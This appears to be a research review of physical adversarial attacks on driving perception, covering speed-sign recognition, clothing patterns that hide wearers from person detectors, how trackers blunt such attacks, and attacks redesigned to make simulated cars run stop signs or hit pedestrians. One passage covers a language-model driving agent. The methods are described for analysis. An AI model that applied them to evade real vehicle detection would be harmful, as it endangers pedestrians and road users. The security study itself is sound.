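Sign recognition has become much more common since the McAfee test. Wang and colleagues found evidence that 13 of the 15 best-selling US brands, including Tesla, have it. The European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in every new car since 2024. The system must display the speed limit and either warn the driver or control the car's speed, according to an annex published by the Council of the European Union.

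The European Union (2023) defines the speed control function as one meant to keep the car at or below the limit the system has determined. The driver can override it. If the system misread a 35 mph sign as 85 mph, the car would lose a safeguard but would not accelerate by itself. A false limit of 5 mph could hold the car back, which is more dangerous on a fast road.

Intelligent adaptive cruise control is closer to what McAfee exploited. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026), a test protocol from the European car-safety body, defines it as cruise control that takes its speed from the speed-limit reading "with or without driver confirmation". Confirmation could make a large difference, because a driver who has to approve a change from 35 to 85 will probably refuse. Without it, the car changes speed automatically and the driver has to notice the mistake afterwards.

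These functions already misread many signs that nobody has altered. The British vehicle-testing organisation Thatcham Research tested three cars on the road, and Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives the results for two. An MG ZS displayed the correct limit after only 74.3% of speed-limit changes, and a BMW i5 after 90.3%. Both met the EU standard, which requires the correct limit over 90% of the distance driven, because missing a change on a short stretch of road hardly affects that figure. Business Motoring's *Too low a BYD in ADAS safety tests* reports that, in another test, the speed assistance in a BYD Atto 3 with intelligent adaptive cruise control misinterpreted signs.

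All three cars Thatcham tested sometimes displayed speed limits that do not exist in the UK, such as 5 or 100 mph. Thatcham warned that such readings could make cars with adaptive cruise control brake or accelerate harshly. The readings also suggest that the software did not reliably reject implausible limits. Doing so would have stopped the taped sign from working.

A digital map could provide that check, as Mobileye argued. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* describes speed assistance as relying on cameras and maps. The car-park tests cannot show how much a map helps, because no map would have included the temporary signs. For 12 of the 13 US brands with sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or on websites that the cars used anything but the camera.

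Even a good map cannot always override a car's camera, because roadworks and new limits may be missing from the map. The European Union (2021) says in the preamble to its rules that a real numerical sign should always take precedence over other information in the vehicle. That is sensible for unaltered signs, but a system that follows it strictly would also let a taped sign override a correct map.

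## Patterned clothing that hides a person from a detector

Unlike a stop sign, which is flat, still and standard in shape and colour, a pattern on clothing has to work on people who look different from one another, and keep working as they move, the cloth folds and the camera's view changes. Researchers have worked on this problem since 2019, and the newest outfits hide their wearers from detection software in most frames of a video. But nearly all the tests used general-purpose detectors and footage recorded from a few metres away. No one appears to have published a test of such a garment on a production car or its automatic emergency braking.

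### How a detector decides that a person is there

An object detector scores many candidate boxes of different sizes and shapes all over the image. Wu, Lim and colleagues explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that hundreds or thousands of these boxes usually overlap with any one object. To avoid reporting the same pedestrian many times, the detector keeps the highest-scoring box and discards the lower-scoring boxes that overlap with it, a step called non-maximum suppression.

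This step also makes a person hard to hide. Suppose three boxes around a pedestrian score 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60, and the detector reports anything above 0.5. Normally it keeps the first box and discards the other two. If a pattern lowers the first score to 0.20, the detector reports the second box instead. The pattern hides the pedestrian only if it lowers all three scores below 0.5.

Wu and colleagues therefore designed their patterns to minimise a sum over all the candidate boxes,

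Σ max(*s* + 1, 0)²,

where *s* is a box's score on a scale on which anything above zero counts as a detection. A box that scores 2 adds 9 to the sum, a box that scores 0 adds 1, and a box at −1 or below adds nothing. The search therefore concentrates on the most confident boxes and wastes no effort on those already well below the threshold.

A pattern that covers only the torso can suppress boxes that also contain the head and legs, because the network calculates each score from a wide area of the image, and the torso lies near the middle of most boxes that fit a standing person. When Wu and colleagues mapped YOLOv2's scores across photographs, the scores dropped where the people with patches stood. Alignment matters, though. The pattern from Thys and colleagues was off centre in the digital examples where it failed to hide someone.

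### From a flat board to a T-shirt

YOLOv2 gives each box an objectness score, for how likely it is to contain any object, and class scores, for what the object is. Thys and colleagues made patterns to lower each kind of score. Their best pattern lowered the objectness score, and the detector found only about a quarter of the people in the test images. It still found 77.6% when the pattern lowered only the class score for "person". Lowering the class score tends to make the detector report a different object. A car would probably still treat a mislabelled box as an obstacle, so a pattern that removes the box is the greater concern.

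The design spread quickly online, which probably encouraged the makers of T-shirts that claim to evade AI, according to Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras*. But Thys and colleagues had tested it only on a rigid board. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the same method to make a pattern for a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. The shirt hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames.

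Xu and colleagues attributed the failure to folds in the cloth, which earlier design loops had not simulated. They modelled the folds in four steps:

1. They filmed people walking in a T-shirt printed with a checkerboard.
2. Software located the corners of the squares in each frame, up to 128 of them.
3. They matched the corners between pairs of frames to find how far each had moved.
4. They fitted a smooth warp, called a thin-plate spline, to those movements, and applied such warps to the adversarial pattern during the design loop.

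The spline gives the sideways shift of a point at position (*x*, *y*) as

*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*y* + Σ *c*ᵢ · *r*ᵢ² log *r*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is the distance from the point to corner *i*, and the *a* and *c* values come from the film. A second formula of the same form gives the vertical shift. The first three terms can only slide, stretch or slant the whole pattern, which is enough for a board. The sum adds a local bend around each corner, as in cloth.

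These are the attack success rates, the share of frames in which the attack worked:

| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, filmed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without folds | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with folds | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The team recorded 24 test videos with an iPhone X, each showing two or three people walking, one of them in the adversarial T-shirt. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found a companion in ordinary clothes, so that the shirt wasn't credited when the detector was performing badly. The confidence threshold for a detection was a fairly high 0.7, so a wearer detected with a confidence of 0.65 counted as hidden, but both detectors still found more than 97% of people in normal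 clothing at that threshold.

The team also had to balance the pattern's strength against its smoothness. A version with a weaker smoothness penalty succeeded against YOLOv2 in 82% of digital frames but only 51% of filmed ones, probably because the camera could not resolve its sharper detail.

### Sweatshirts, and a disagreement about folds

Wu and colleagues printed their patterns on sweatshirts and photographed one person wearing them at ten locations, from the front and back, at two distances. They counted a full success only when the detector drew no box around the wearer. The best sweatshirts fully succeeded in about half of the photographs against YOLOv2, the detector they were designed for, but worked poorly against other detectors.

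This poor transfer contrasts with the digital tests, where a pattern designed on YOLOv2 lowered the average precision of a version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5. (Average precision is a score out of 100 that penalises both missed people and false detections.) However, a plain grey patch lowered it to 50.0, so about half of the drop came from covering part of the body. In tests with printed posters, the YOLOv2 pattern was much less effective when the team held it upside down. The pattern therefore seems to exploit something specific in the detector, and a busy print alone would not have the same effect.

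Adding thin-plate splines made Wu and colleagues' patterns worse, contrary to what Xu and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues suspected that the extra distortions made the design problem too difficult. They also simulated random crumpling, whereas Xu and colleagues measured how a real shirt deformed as its wearer walked. Two later studies, described below, found that realistic cloth modelling greatly improved success on real garments, so the way Wu and colleagues simulated folds probably explains their result.

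### Patterns for every side of the body

A camera to one side of a person captures only a strip of the pattern on the chest, which may not be enough to fool a detector. Hu, Huang and colleagues called this the segment-missing problem in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*. When they filmed people turning in a full circle in clothes with the earlier patterns of Thys and Xu, YOLOv2's average precision stayed above 99 out of 100.

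In 2022, they designed a texture in which any piece lowers the detector's scores. They first trained a network to generate texture in any size, then searched for a small unit that repeats without visible seams, like a wallpaper pattern. During the search, the program cut pieces from random positions, including across the joins between units, and adjusted the unit so that every piece worked. A tailor could then cut a garment of any shape from the printed cloth.

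Two men and a woman wore the clothes and turned slowly, 2 metres from a camera 1.38 metres above the ground. The researchers took 192 frames of each garment, indoors and outdoors. They counted a frame as a success if the detector drew no box that sufficiently overlapped the wearer, and averaged the success rate over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The average was 74% for YOLOv2, 93% for Faster R-CNN and 86% for Mask R-CNN, a related detector that also outlines objects. Clothes with random colours averaged 9% for YOLOv2 and 0% for the other two.

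Larger garments worked much better. A dress succeeded 89% of the time, a T-shirt 77% and a skirt 29%. All the clothes worked worst from the side, where the least cloth is visible.

The repeating textures were also garish. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) restricted the design to blocks of a few colours that resemble military camouflage. In a survey, 93 people rated from 1 to 7 how natural several T-shirts looked. The adversarial camouflage averaged 4.89, compared with 5.05 and 6.08 for two ordinary prints.

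This team designed the pattern on a 3D model of a person wearing a T-shirt and trousers. A garment's pieces lie flat and separate before sewing, so if a program stretches that flat layout to imitate folds, colours from the back of the shirt can end up on the front. The researchers therefore made a second layout in which parts that meet at a seam stay next to each other, stretched the pattern there, and transferred the result to the sewing layout for printing.

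Three male actors of similar height wore the finished clothes. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 85.94% of frames, compared with 19.27% for camouflage designed without the simulated folds and 0% for random camouflage.

### When a badly drawn box counts as a miss

In most of these studies, researchers judge whether the detector found someone by comparing its box with one they drew by hand. They measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and commonly require at least 0.5. If the detector's box contains the hand-drawn box but has three times its area, the overlap is only a third. The attack then counts as a success, even though the detector has clearly found someone.

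The team behind the camouflage checked how much this mattered, including for its own lead author's earlier texture. These are the digital success rates on Faster R-CNN:

| Overlap required for a detection | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 99.52% |
| 0.3 | 87.05% | 99.40% |
| 0.1 | 21.73% | 99.21% |
| 0.01 | 1.44% | 95.18% |

The repeating texture mostly made Faster R-CNN draw the box badly and hardly ever hid anyone completely. The 93% success rate on film used the 0.5 rule, so many of those successes may have been oversized boxes too. Such a box would still show a car that somebody was ahead, though it might give the wrong distance. The effect seems to depend on the detector. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a digital comparison on YOLOv3 in which the same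 texture's success fell only from 82.3% to 76.9% between the strictest and loosest of these rules.

The 0.5 rule was still in use in 2026, when Huang and colleagues applied it to garments designed to evade roadside cameras. They mounted the cameras 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors.

### Hiding for a whole video

An outfit that works in most frames may still fail to hide anyone, because a security guard or a tracking program may need only one detection. Zhou and colleagues tried to suppress detection throughout a walk. Their design program simulated a person walking in a shirt, trousers and a hat, with fabrics that ranged from light and soft to heavy and stiff. It then gave each frame *t* the weight

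*w*ₜ = exp(2*L*ₜ) ÷ Σ exp(2*L*ₖ),

where *L*ₜ is the detector's confidence in that frame and the sum covers all the frames. In a walk of only two frames, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, the first would get 83% of the weight. The search therefore works mainly on the moments when the wearer is easiest to detect.

For the physical test, the team filmed the outfit from 2.5 to 3 metres above the ground, with the wearer starting 3 metres away. Each clip lasted about three seconds, or 180 frames. A frame counted as a success if YOLOv3's confidence was below 0.3 or the overlap was below 0.1, a stricter test than most. On average, 86.2% of the frames in a clip met this standard, but in only 39.6% of clips did the wearer escape detection from start to finish.

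If misses had been independent from frame to frame, almost no clip would have been free of detections, because 0.862 to the power of 180 is practically zero. The misses must therefore have come in long runs, with the outfit hiding its wearer throughout some clips and failing in parts of others. As with the road signs, an average over frames does not show this difference.

Removing parts of the method had a larger effect on whole clips than on single frames:

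| Physical test of Zhou and colleagues | Average share of frames | Share of clips with no detection |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| No hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Each frame designed separately | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| No cloth simulation | 56.6% | 2.1% |

The team suggests that the hat matters because the head is a strong sign of a person. The camera also looked down at about 65 degrees, so the hat filled much more of its view than it would for a camera behind a windscreen. The viewing angle can affect how well a design works. On YOLOv3, the 2023 camouflage succeeded in 94.5% of its creators' digital tests but only about 41% of Zhou and colleagues' digital tests, which showed it from 40 to 70 degrees above.

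### The newest camouflage

In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) built camouflage from small tiles. A program adjusted the shapes in each tile and chose where to put it on a T-shirt and trousers. To design and test the pattern, they rendered a 3D person in the clothes and pasted the image into street scenes from the driving dataset nuScenes, with versions for rain, sunshine, dusk and night. They used ten detectors and reported an average success rate of 86.2% in digital tests. On real clothes, the success rate was above 90% at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

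Much of the recent improvement over older patterns seems to come from covering more of the body. In digital tests on YOLOv5, the pattern of Thys and colleagues succeeded 12.6% of the time when it covered part of the clothing, no better than random camouflage, and 62.1% of the time when it was repeated over the whole outfit. Repeating the 2022 texture over the whole outfit raised its success rate from 39.1% to 96.9%, close to the 97.5% for *AdvTiles*. The new design's main advantage over the repeated texture is therefore that it looks more like normal clothing.

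The table summarises the physical tests. Where a study tried several garments or detectors, it gives the main ones.

| Garment | Detector | Camera and distance | Wearers | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board, Thys and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Video camera, distance not given | Not given | No formal criterion | No rate given |
| T-shirt, Xu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | iPhone X, various distances | Five | Detector misses the wearer and finds a companion, threshold 0.7 | 57% of frames |
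| Sweatshirt, Wu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Photographs from two distances | One | No box around the wearer | About 50% of photographs |
| Repeating texture, Hu and colleagues | YOLOv2 | Fixed at a height of 1.38 m, 2 m away | Three | No box with an overlap above 0.5, averaged over nine thresholds | 74% |
| Camouflage, Hu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | Several angles, mostly effective within 4 m | Three | No box with an overlap of at least 0.1 | 86% of frames |
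| Shirt, trousers and hat, Zhou and colleagues | YOLOv3 | 2.5 to 3 m high, starting 3 m away | Not given | Confidence below 0.3 or overlap below 0.1 | 86% of frames, 40% of clips |
| Tiled camouflage, *AdvTiles* | Not named for the physical test | Full circle, distance not given in the main paper | Not given | Attack success rate, thresholds not given | Above 90% at most angles |

The figures in the results column are not a reliable measure of progress, because the tests used different detectors, cameras and criteria. A 57% success rate with two people walking about may be more impressive than 74% with one person turning on the spot.

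The studies also use few wearers. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) reviewed seven studies of adversarial clothing, hats and glasses and found that none had tested more than ten people. The wearers were often the researchers or their friends and colleagues. Their height and weight rarely varied, so nobody could tell whether body shape affected the result. The later studies recruited wearers more formally, but the three actors who wore Hu and colleagues' camouflage were all between 175 and 178 centimetres tall.

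### Why the results vary so much

Detectors differ in how they arrange and score candidate boxes, so a pattern designed on one may not work on another. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt patterns succeeded in only 10 to 13% of digital frames when tested on a detector they weren't designed on. The 2023 camouflage, designed on Faster R-CNN, reached 92.22% on Mask R-CNN, which extends the same design, but only 23.26% on YOLOv3. Wu and colleagues found that FCOS, which detects the centres of objects, was the easiest detector to fool with printed posters but resisted the sweatshirts. They suggested that this was because a shirt looks more like the clothing in its training images than a person holding a poster does.

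Designing a pattern on several detectors helps it fool more than one, but lowers its success rate on each. Xu and colleagues designed one pattern for both YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, giving extra weight to whichever was harder to fool. In digital tests it succeeded 53% of the time on YOLOv2 and 47% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 74% and 61% for patterns made for each detector alone. Zhou and colleagues' outfit transferred better, fooling four detectors not used in its design in 63 to 84% of filmed frames. They credit the range of movements, fabrics and views in their simulation.

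A shirt, like a sign, fills fewer pixels from farther away. Suppose a camera covers 60 degrees horizontally and the software shrinks each frame to 416 pixels across, the size that Xu and colleagues used. A shirt front 40 centimetres wide is then about 36 pixels wide in the frame at 4 metres and 21 at 7 metres. Their T-shirt worked well up to 4 metres, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

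Wu and colleagues investigated this loss with "paper dolls", which were printed photographs of people that they dressed in small printed patterns and photographed again. These patterns fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than full-sized posters did. Because the printouts were accurate, the team concluded that most of the loss came from the camera, its processing and image compression.

Detectors also miss more people in ordinary clothing at longer distances, which can make an adversarial garment look more effective than it is. In the digital tests for *AdvTiles*, the success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres, while the rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%. The design's advantage over random camouflage shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) found that distance, angle, height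 and light level affect a detector's confidence even without an adversarial pattern, and that street scenes can contain blind spots.

Pose matters mainly because it hides or distorts the print. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 63% of frames when they ran on the spot, 53% when they crouched and 32% when they sat. It worked within about 20 degrees of a front view, but success fell sharply at 30 degrees. It also failed when a hand covered enough of the print. Busy surroundings reduced success less, with rates of 73% in an office, 65% in a car park and 54% at a crossroads.

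### What the tests show about cars

These studies show that clothing can hide people from several widely used detectors at short range, but not that a car would fail to stop. Carmakers train their own networks on their own images, and none of the garments described here was designed or tested using one of those networks. The street scenes used for *AdvTiles* make the backgrounds more realistic, but the test still used public detectors.

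The short range is a further reason for doubt. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour that brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about

11.1² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 8 metres

to stop. If a T-shirt hides its wearer only within 4 metres, the car should have detected the pedestrian and started braking before the pattern took effect.

That argument is weaker than it looks because the limit depends on the camera's resolution as well as distance. With 1,920 pixels across the same 60-degree view, the shirt front in the earlier example would span 36 pixels at about 18 metres, so a sharper camera could record the pattern from much farther away. But it would also give the detector a clearer view of the wearer's head and legs, and patches designed on small images usually do poorly in high-resolution driving scenes. Only a test on a car could show which effect is larger.

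In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, practitioners assessed a method that puts an adversarial T-shirt on a simulated pedestrian. They called it highly relevant because they had seen ordinary clothing colours cause their systems to miss pedestrians partly or entirely, for example when a person blended into the background.

The closest evidence from production cars also concerns ordinary clothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US organisation, tested automatic emergency braking on a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester (David Kidd and Watson Spivey, 2024). Each car approached at 40 kilometres an hour while an adult-sized mannequin crossed the road. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips. Portable lights set the illumination at the crossing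 to one of three levels, from none to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends.

Two of the cars hit the mannequin in most of the trials, according to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi-vis clothing, IIHS says*. The Honda did not slow for reflective clothing, and the Mazda did not stop for the reflective strips, road.cc reported. The Subaru stopped in every trial but one, and in that one it slowed by more than 80%, according to CarExpert's *Reflective clothing could make you invisible to AEB systems*.

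The result shows that clothing can determine whether a production car brakes for a pedestrian at night, and that the effect varies greatly between models. It doesn't measure how well an adversarial pattern would work, because nobody had optimised these clothes against a detector. The braking systems already help least at night. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that this kind of braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads.

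CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* reports an informal test by Jason Carr, who lives in Arizona. He stood near the road in a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign, and Waymo robotaxis stopped, then drove on when he walked away or covered the picture. Some viewers objected that the cars might have stopped for the pedestrian, so he tried again from the footpath. This was an appearing attack that used a picture of a real sign, and the shirt did not hide its wearer.

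*Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) reports clothing that hides people from detectors using event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. In full driving simulations, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that cars hit a pedestrian in an adversarial T-shirt in about 47% of runs, whereas Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found that a single pedestrian standing at the roadside did not make the driving system fail.

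## When a perception error changes what the car does

A car can miss a stop sign in half of its camera frames and still stop at the line. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) separate model-level failures, such as a missed detection, from system-level failures, in which the vehicle breaks a safety or functional requirement. Their search returned 9,748 papers, and they selected only 21 as highly relevant to system-level attacks. A missed detection leads to a collision only if the tracker doesn't correct it, it lasts until the car is too close to brake in time, and no other sensor or rule in the planner or controller catches it.

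### How a tracker covers for the detector

Driving software does not normally brake for an object detected in only one frame. As Jia, Lu and colleagues explain in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), a tracker usually starts following an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and drops it only after a much longer run of misses. One recommended setting is 0.2 seconds to start and 2 seconds to drop, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

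To erase an object that the car is already tracking, a hiding attack has to work 60 times in a row. If it works in 98% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance of that is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30.

Jia and colleagues knew of no attack that reached even 98%.

They also found a way to exploit the tracker. If a pattern makes the detector report another car's box slightly to one side, the tracker calculates that the car is moving that way. When the detector recovers, the real car may no longer match its track. The false track then drifts for up to 2 seconds, while the real car goes untracked for 0.2 seconds. In 20 video clips from a driving dataset, shifting the box in three consecutive frames produced this effect almost every time. Attacks that only erased the box for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time.

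The tracker's output did not control a car in that test. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels only 2.7 metres in 0.2 seconds, so losing track of the vehicle ahead for that long would cause a crash only if there was already little margin. A phantom car that appears to cut in for 2 seconds seems more likely to change what the car does, by making it brake hard.

### A stop sign at 30 miles an hour

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres per second, with a camera that records 20 frames a second. It moves 0.67 metres between frames. If it brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs

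13.4² ÷ (2 × 6) ≈ 15 metres

to stop. If the detector can normally find the sign from 45 metres away, the car has 30 metres, or about 45 frames, in which to start tracking it. At this frame rate, the settings above become 4 consecutive detections to start a track and 40 consecutive misses to drop it.

The table shows how often a hiding attack would succeed if every frame were independent:

| Share of frames in which the attack works | Chance that the car never starts tracking the sign | Chance that the car drops a sign it is already tracking, after 40 frames |
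|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | practically 0% |
| 70% | 78% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 99.6% | 1.5% |
| 98% | over 99.9% | 45% |

An attack that works in 70% of frames would usually keep the car from tracking the sign, but it will almost certainly fail once tracking has begun. The car covers 27 metres in 40 frames, so if it is already tracking the sign, a single detection between 42 and 15 metres away is enough to keep tracking it until the car has to brake. Production cars that remember a sign until they have passed it are even harder to fool this way.

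Within the last 15 metres, whether the car detects the sign makes little difference, because it is either already braking or too close to stop in time. This limits patterns that work only from close up. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* describes a test in which a phone inside a car filmed a pedestrian with a printed patch on the chest. A small detector missed the person for more than 2 seconds, from 4 metres away until the collision, so the car must have been moving at walking pace. At 30 miles an hour, it would cover those 4 metres in 0.3 seconds and would already be too close to stop.

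### Stop signs in a full driving pipeline

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, a 2023 study from UC Irvine and Drexel University, tested whether earlier attacks could make a car run a stop sign. The researchers printed full-size signs with patterns from three attacks (Eykholt's, Zhao's and the one in *Fooling the Eyes*). They filmed the signs from 45 down to 4 metres away and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. In a driving simulator, they deleted some of the car's detections of the sign to match the measured rates. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and the speed controller used in OpenPilot.

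For every attack, the car stopped in all ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour. The same attacks had hidden the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over all distances.

The attacks failed because they were weakest just before the braking point. With Zhao's pattern, for example, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away. At 30 miles an hour, the car crosses that stretch in about seven frames. The chance of four detections in a row in those frames is about 86%, and counting detections from farther away raises it.

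The 71% average also overstates the attack's effect. Eykholt's pattern was tested on YOLO v2, which could not detect even an ordinary stop sign from more than 20 metres away, so five of the nine distance ranges counted as almost perfect successes. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The pattern hindered detection only within 10 metres, which is too late to matter even at 25 miles an hour.

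The researchers then redesigned the attacks around the pipeline. A distant sign grows slowly in the image and a near one quickly, so the number of frames in which the sign has a given size falls with the square of that size. Earlier designs had treated all sizes as equally common, while the new ones matched this distribution. The researchers also excluded distances too short for the car to stop and concentrated on the stretch where detecting the sign determines whether it stops. Within that stretch, the share of frames in which the attacks worked rose from 27–34% to 57–85%.

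These are the shares of runs in which the car ran the sign:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
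| *Fooling the Eyes*, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The average rise is about 70 percentage points. The comparison leaves out speeds at which the car did not reliably stop for an ordinary sign, and the 10% result needed a further penalty to make the pattern smoother. The attack works better at higher speeds because a faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the patterns are more effective.

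Gentle braking has the same effect. At 35 miles an hour, a car that brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared needs 36 metres to stop, compared with 20 metres at 6 metres per second squared. The original attack on YOLO v5 never made the car run the sign with hard braking, but with gentle braking it did so in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The zeros in the table therefore depend partly on the car braking hard at the last moment.

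They may also depend on the simulation deleting detections at random, frame by frame. On a real road, a detector tends to miss an object for several consecutive frames, as happened in the clothing videos of Zhou and colleagues. An attacker needs a long run of misses to keep a sign untracked, so tracking may protect a real car less than this experiment suggests.

### The same test with pedestrians

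The researchers repeated the experiment with the adversarial T-shirt of Xu and colleagues, and this time even the original design caused collisions. The car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors: 7% at 25 miles an hour, 53% at 30 and 80% at 35. The redesigned shirt raised the overall rate to 82%.

So older attacks can have some effect on a full system, but the 47% is less reliable than the stop-sign results. The researchers added the pattern to real footage digitally, which avoids the losses of printing and filming. The pattern seemed to work best from more than 15 metres away, whereas the printed shirt of Xu and colleagues stopped working beyond about 7 metres. Some of the distant misses may be people the detectors would have missed anyway, and the results include no pedestrian in an ordinary shirt for comparison.

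### Why stopping a car is easier than steering it

Rules in the planner and controller can block an error that gets past the tracker or arises in a system without one. In the experiment by Wong and colleagues, these rules prevented adversarial patches from steering the cars off course, although the patches could still stop them. The researchers tested TCP, NEAT and Rails, three camera-based driving agents without lidar from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software. They had full access to each agent's network but assumed no knowledge of its rules or controller.

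The researchers made a separate patch to stop each agent. Their strategy worked on more than one agent, but they did not show that a single printed pattern would. In the tests on TCP, neither a patch of random noise nor one designed without accounting for the simulator's lighting stopped the car.

The researchers tested whether a stronger steering patch would have worked on TCP or NEAT by manually setting the direction of the planned path to a constant left turn. The car stayed in its lane because both agents override a path that points too far from the GPS route. For TCP, this rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

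The GPS rule checks where the car is heading but not whether it should be moving, which probably explains much of the difference. Engineers could add a rule that overrides unexpected stops, but if it overrode a necessary stop, the car could hit a pedestrian. Stopping unnecessarily is usually safer than failing to stop, so an attacker will tend to find it easier to stop a cautious system than to steer it.

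The protection may be weaker on a real road. Ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by more than the width of a lane, so a rule based on it might catch a missed turn but not a drift into oncoming traffic. The experiment also covered only one straight road and one right turn.

### Two pedestrians and a flower

Clothing can make a car stop as well as hide a person from it. In a 2026 simulation, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia and put the picture on pedestrians' shirts at a junction in CARLA. They had removed the junction's real stop sign. The car ran SimLingo, which uses a language model to interpret the camera image and was the only one of 27 available agents that stopped properly at stop signs.

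The pattern went either on one pedestrian's shirt or, in two halves, on the shirts of two pedestrians. They either stood still or walked along the pavement at about the speed of the car. An attack succeeded if the car came to a complete stop and the agent gave a stop sign as the reason. These are the numbers of successes in ten runs:

| Shirts | Standing still | Walking with the car |
|---|---|---|
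| One pedestrian, adversarial pattern | 0 | 0 |
| Two pedestrians, adversarial pattern | 0 | 5 |
| Two pedestrians, ordinary picture of the flower | 0 | 3 |
| Two pedestrians, plain shirts | 0 | 1 |

Walking made the attack work, probably because it kept the shirts in view for longer. The car received repeated cues to slow down and was already moving slowly when it reached the junction. The attack also worked with a single pedestrian when the researchers enlarged the figure until the pattern was as big as a real stop sign.

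The evidence that the adversarial design helped is weak. With so few runs, a gap at least as large as 5 against 3 would appear about 65% of the time even if the pattern and the ordinary flower were equally effective. The agent also reported stop signs more often, relative to pedestrians, when the walkers wore the ordinary flower. The pattern was designed using YOLOv5, on which it worked in 32.57% of cases, compared with 0.66% for the ordinary flower, so most of its advantage seems to have been lost in the transfer to SimLingo. Even with no pedestrians in sight, the agent reported a stop sign about six times per run, perhaps because the junction looked like a place for one. The experiment is stronger evidence that a red, roughly sign-shaped picture can stop this agent if it stays in view than that optimising the picture makes it more effective.

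In *Driving into Danger*, an earlier paper with the opposite aim, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2023) designed a clothing pattern to make an agent called Transfuser speed up and hit the pedestrian wearing it. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues criticise the set-up because the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road, facing the car. They call this position quite unrealistic, and it gave the camera an unusually large and steady view of the pattern.

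The criticism is fair, but their own result is weak evidence about whether a car would detect someone already in its path, because they tried to create a false stop sign from the pavement and tested a different agent. Detection also matters most for a person in the road, even if few people stand there facing traffic.

Transfuser is still vulnerable to attacks on its camera, even though it also uses lidar, which should detect a person whatever they are wearing. *AD2* tested Transfuser and a similar agent, InterFuser, in CARLA with blurred images, electromagnetic interference and digitally added ghost objects. The attacks lowered the agents' driving scores by up to 99%, but none used a printed pattern.

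### When a second sensor helps

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* measured how much a second sensor improves automatic emergency braking. In a simulator, a car running OpenPilot approached slower traffic at 50 miles an hour while the researchers inserted errors that made the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 metres farther away than it was. Without any safety features, every run under attack ended in an accident, compared with about one in ten runs without an attack.

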